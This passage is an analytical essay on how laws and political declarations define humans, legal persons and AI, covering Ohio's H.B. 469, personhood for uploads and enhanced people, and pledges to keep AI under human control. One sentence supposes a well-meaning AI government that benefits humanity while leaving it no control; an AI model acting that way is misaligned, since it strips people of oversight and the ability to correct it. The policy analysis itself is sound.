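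As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which comes close to describing a whole brain emulation. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and exclude them from its definition of "person", as *Ohio House Bill 469* explains. Under such a law, a man who uploaded in Ohio might be unable to own his house, and his claim to be conscious would have no legal weight. His lawyer could argue that he has a human mind and doesn't merely simulate one, but the legislature would already have decided that question, which philosophers have not settled.

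Legislators probably weren't trying to exclude him. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws seem to have wanted to reserve personhood for *Homo sapiens* so that other entities would not dilute human rights. Idaho's Tammy Nichols said she did not want "our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". A law with that aim does not stop enhanced children from leaving other children behind.

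Legal personhood is a poor guide to who is in control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up to solve practical problems. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done, but neither rivers nor ships take part in governing. A state could similarly let an upload own property and sue but not vote, which would leave open whether the upload's power counted as human control. Leibo and colleagues think communities confer personhood rather than discover it. That may be true of legal rights, but a community of uploads could then also decide that unaltered people don't need the full bundle.

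The table shows how each text would probably treat the altered beings. "In" means the being would count as a human or natural person.

| Text | Enhanced person | Linked person | Upload | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | In, if born alive as a member of the species | In, on the same condition | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably in | Probably in | Silent, but may count as an AI system | Out |
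| Ohio bill | In | In, though the AI system is not | Probably out | Out |
| Tennessee law | Not excluded | Not excluded, though the AI system is | Out if it counts as an AI system | Out |
| Burnham's call for human control | Probably in | Probably in | Silent | Out |

Political declarations are vaguer than laws. Andy Burnham says humans must always keep control of AI, but he also wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A well-meaning AI government could benefit humanity without leaving it any control, so an agreement that promised only the benefit would be much weaker than his principle. The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers more. According to AFP, its 34 principles fall under five themes, and avoiding concentration of power is a separate theme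 from keeping humans in charge. Its supporters could therefore object to rule by copies of 1,000 people even if they accepted that every copy was human.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China called in its account of the meeting for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although neither government put this in a written statement. Being involved requires less than being in control. An officer linked to an AI system is involved in every strike even if she approves all the strikes it proposes. If one country put an uploaded general in charge of its missiles, it could claim to have kept its word, and the other country could disagree.
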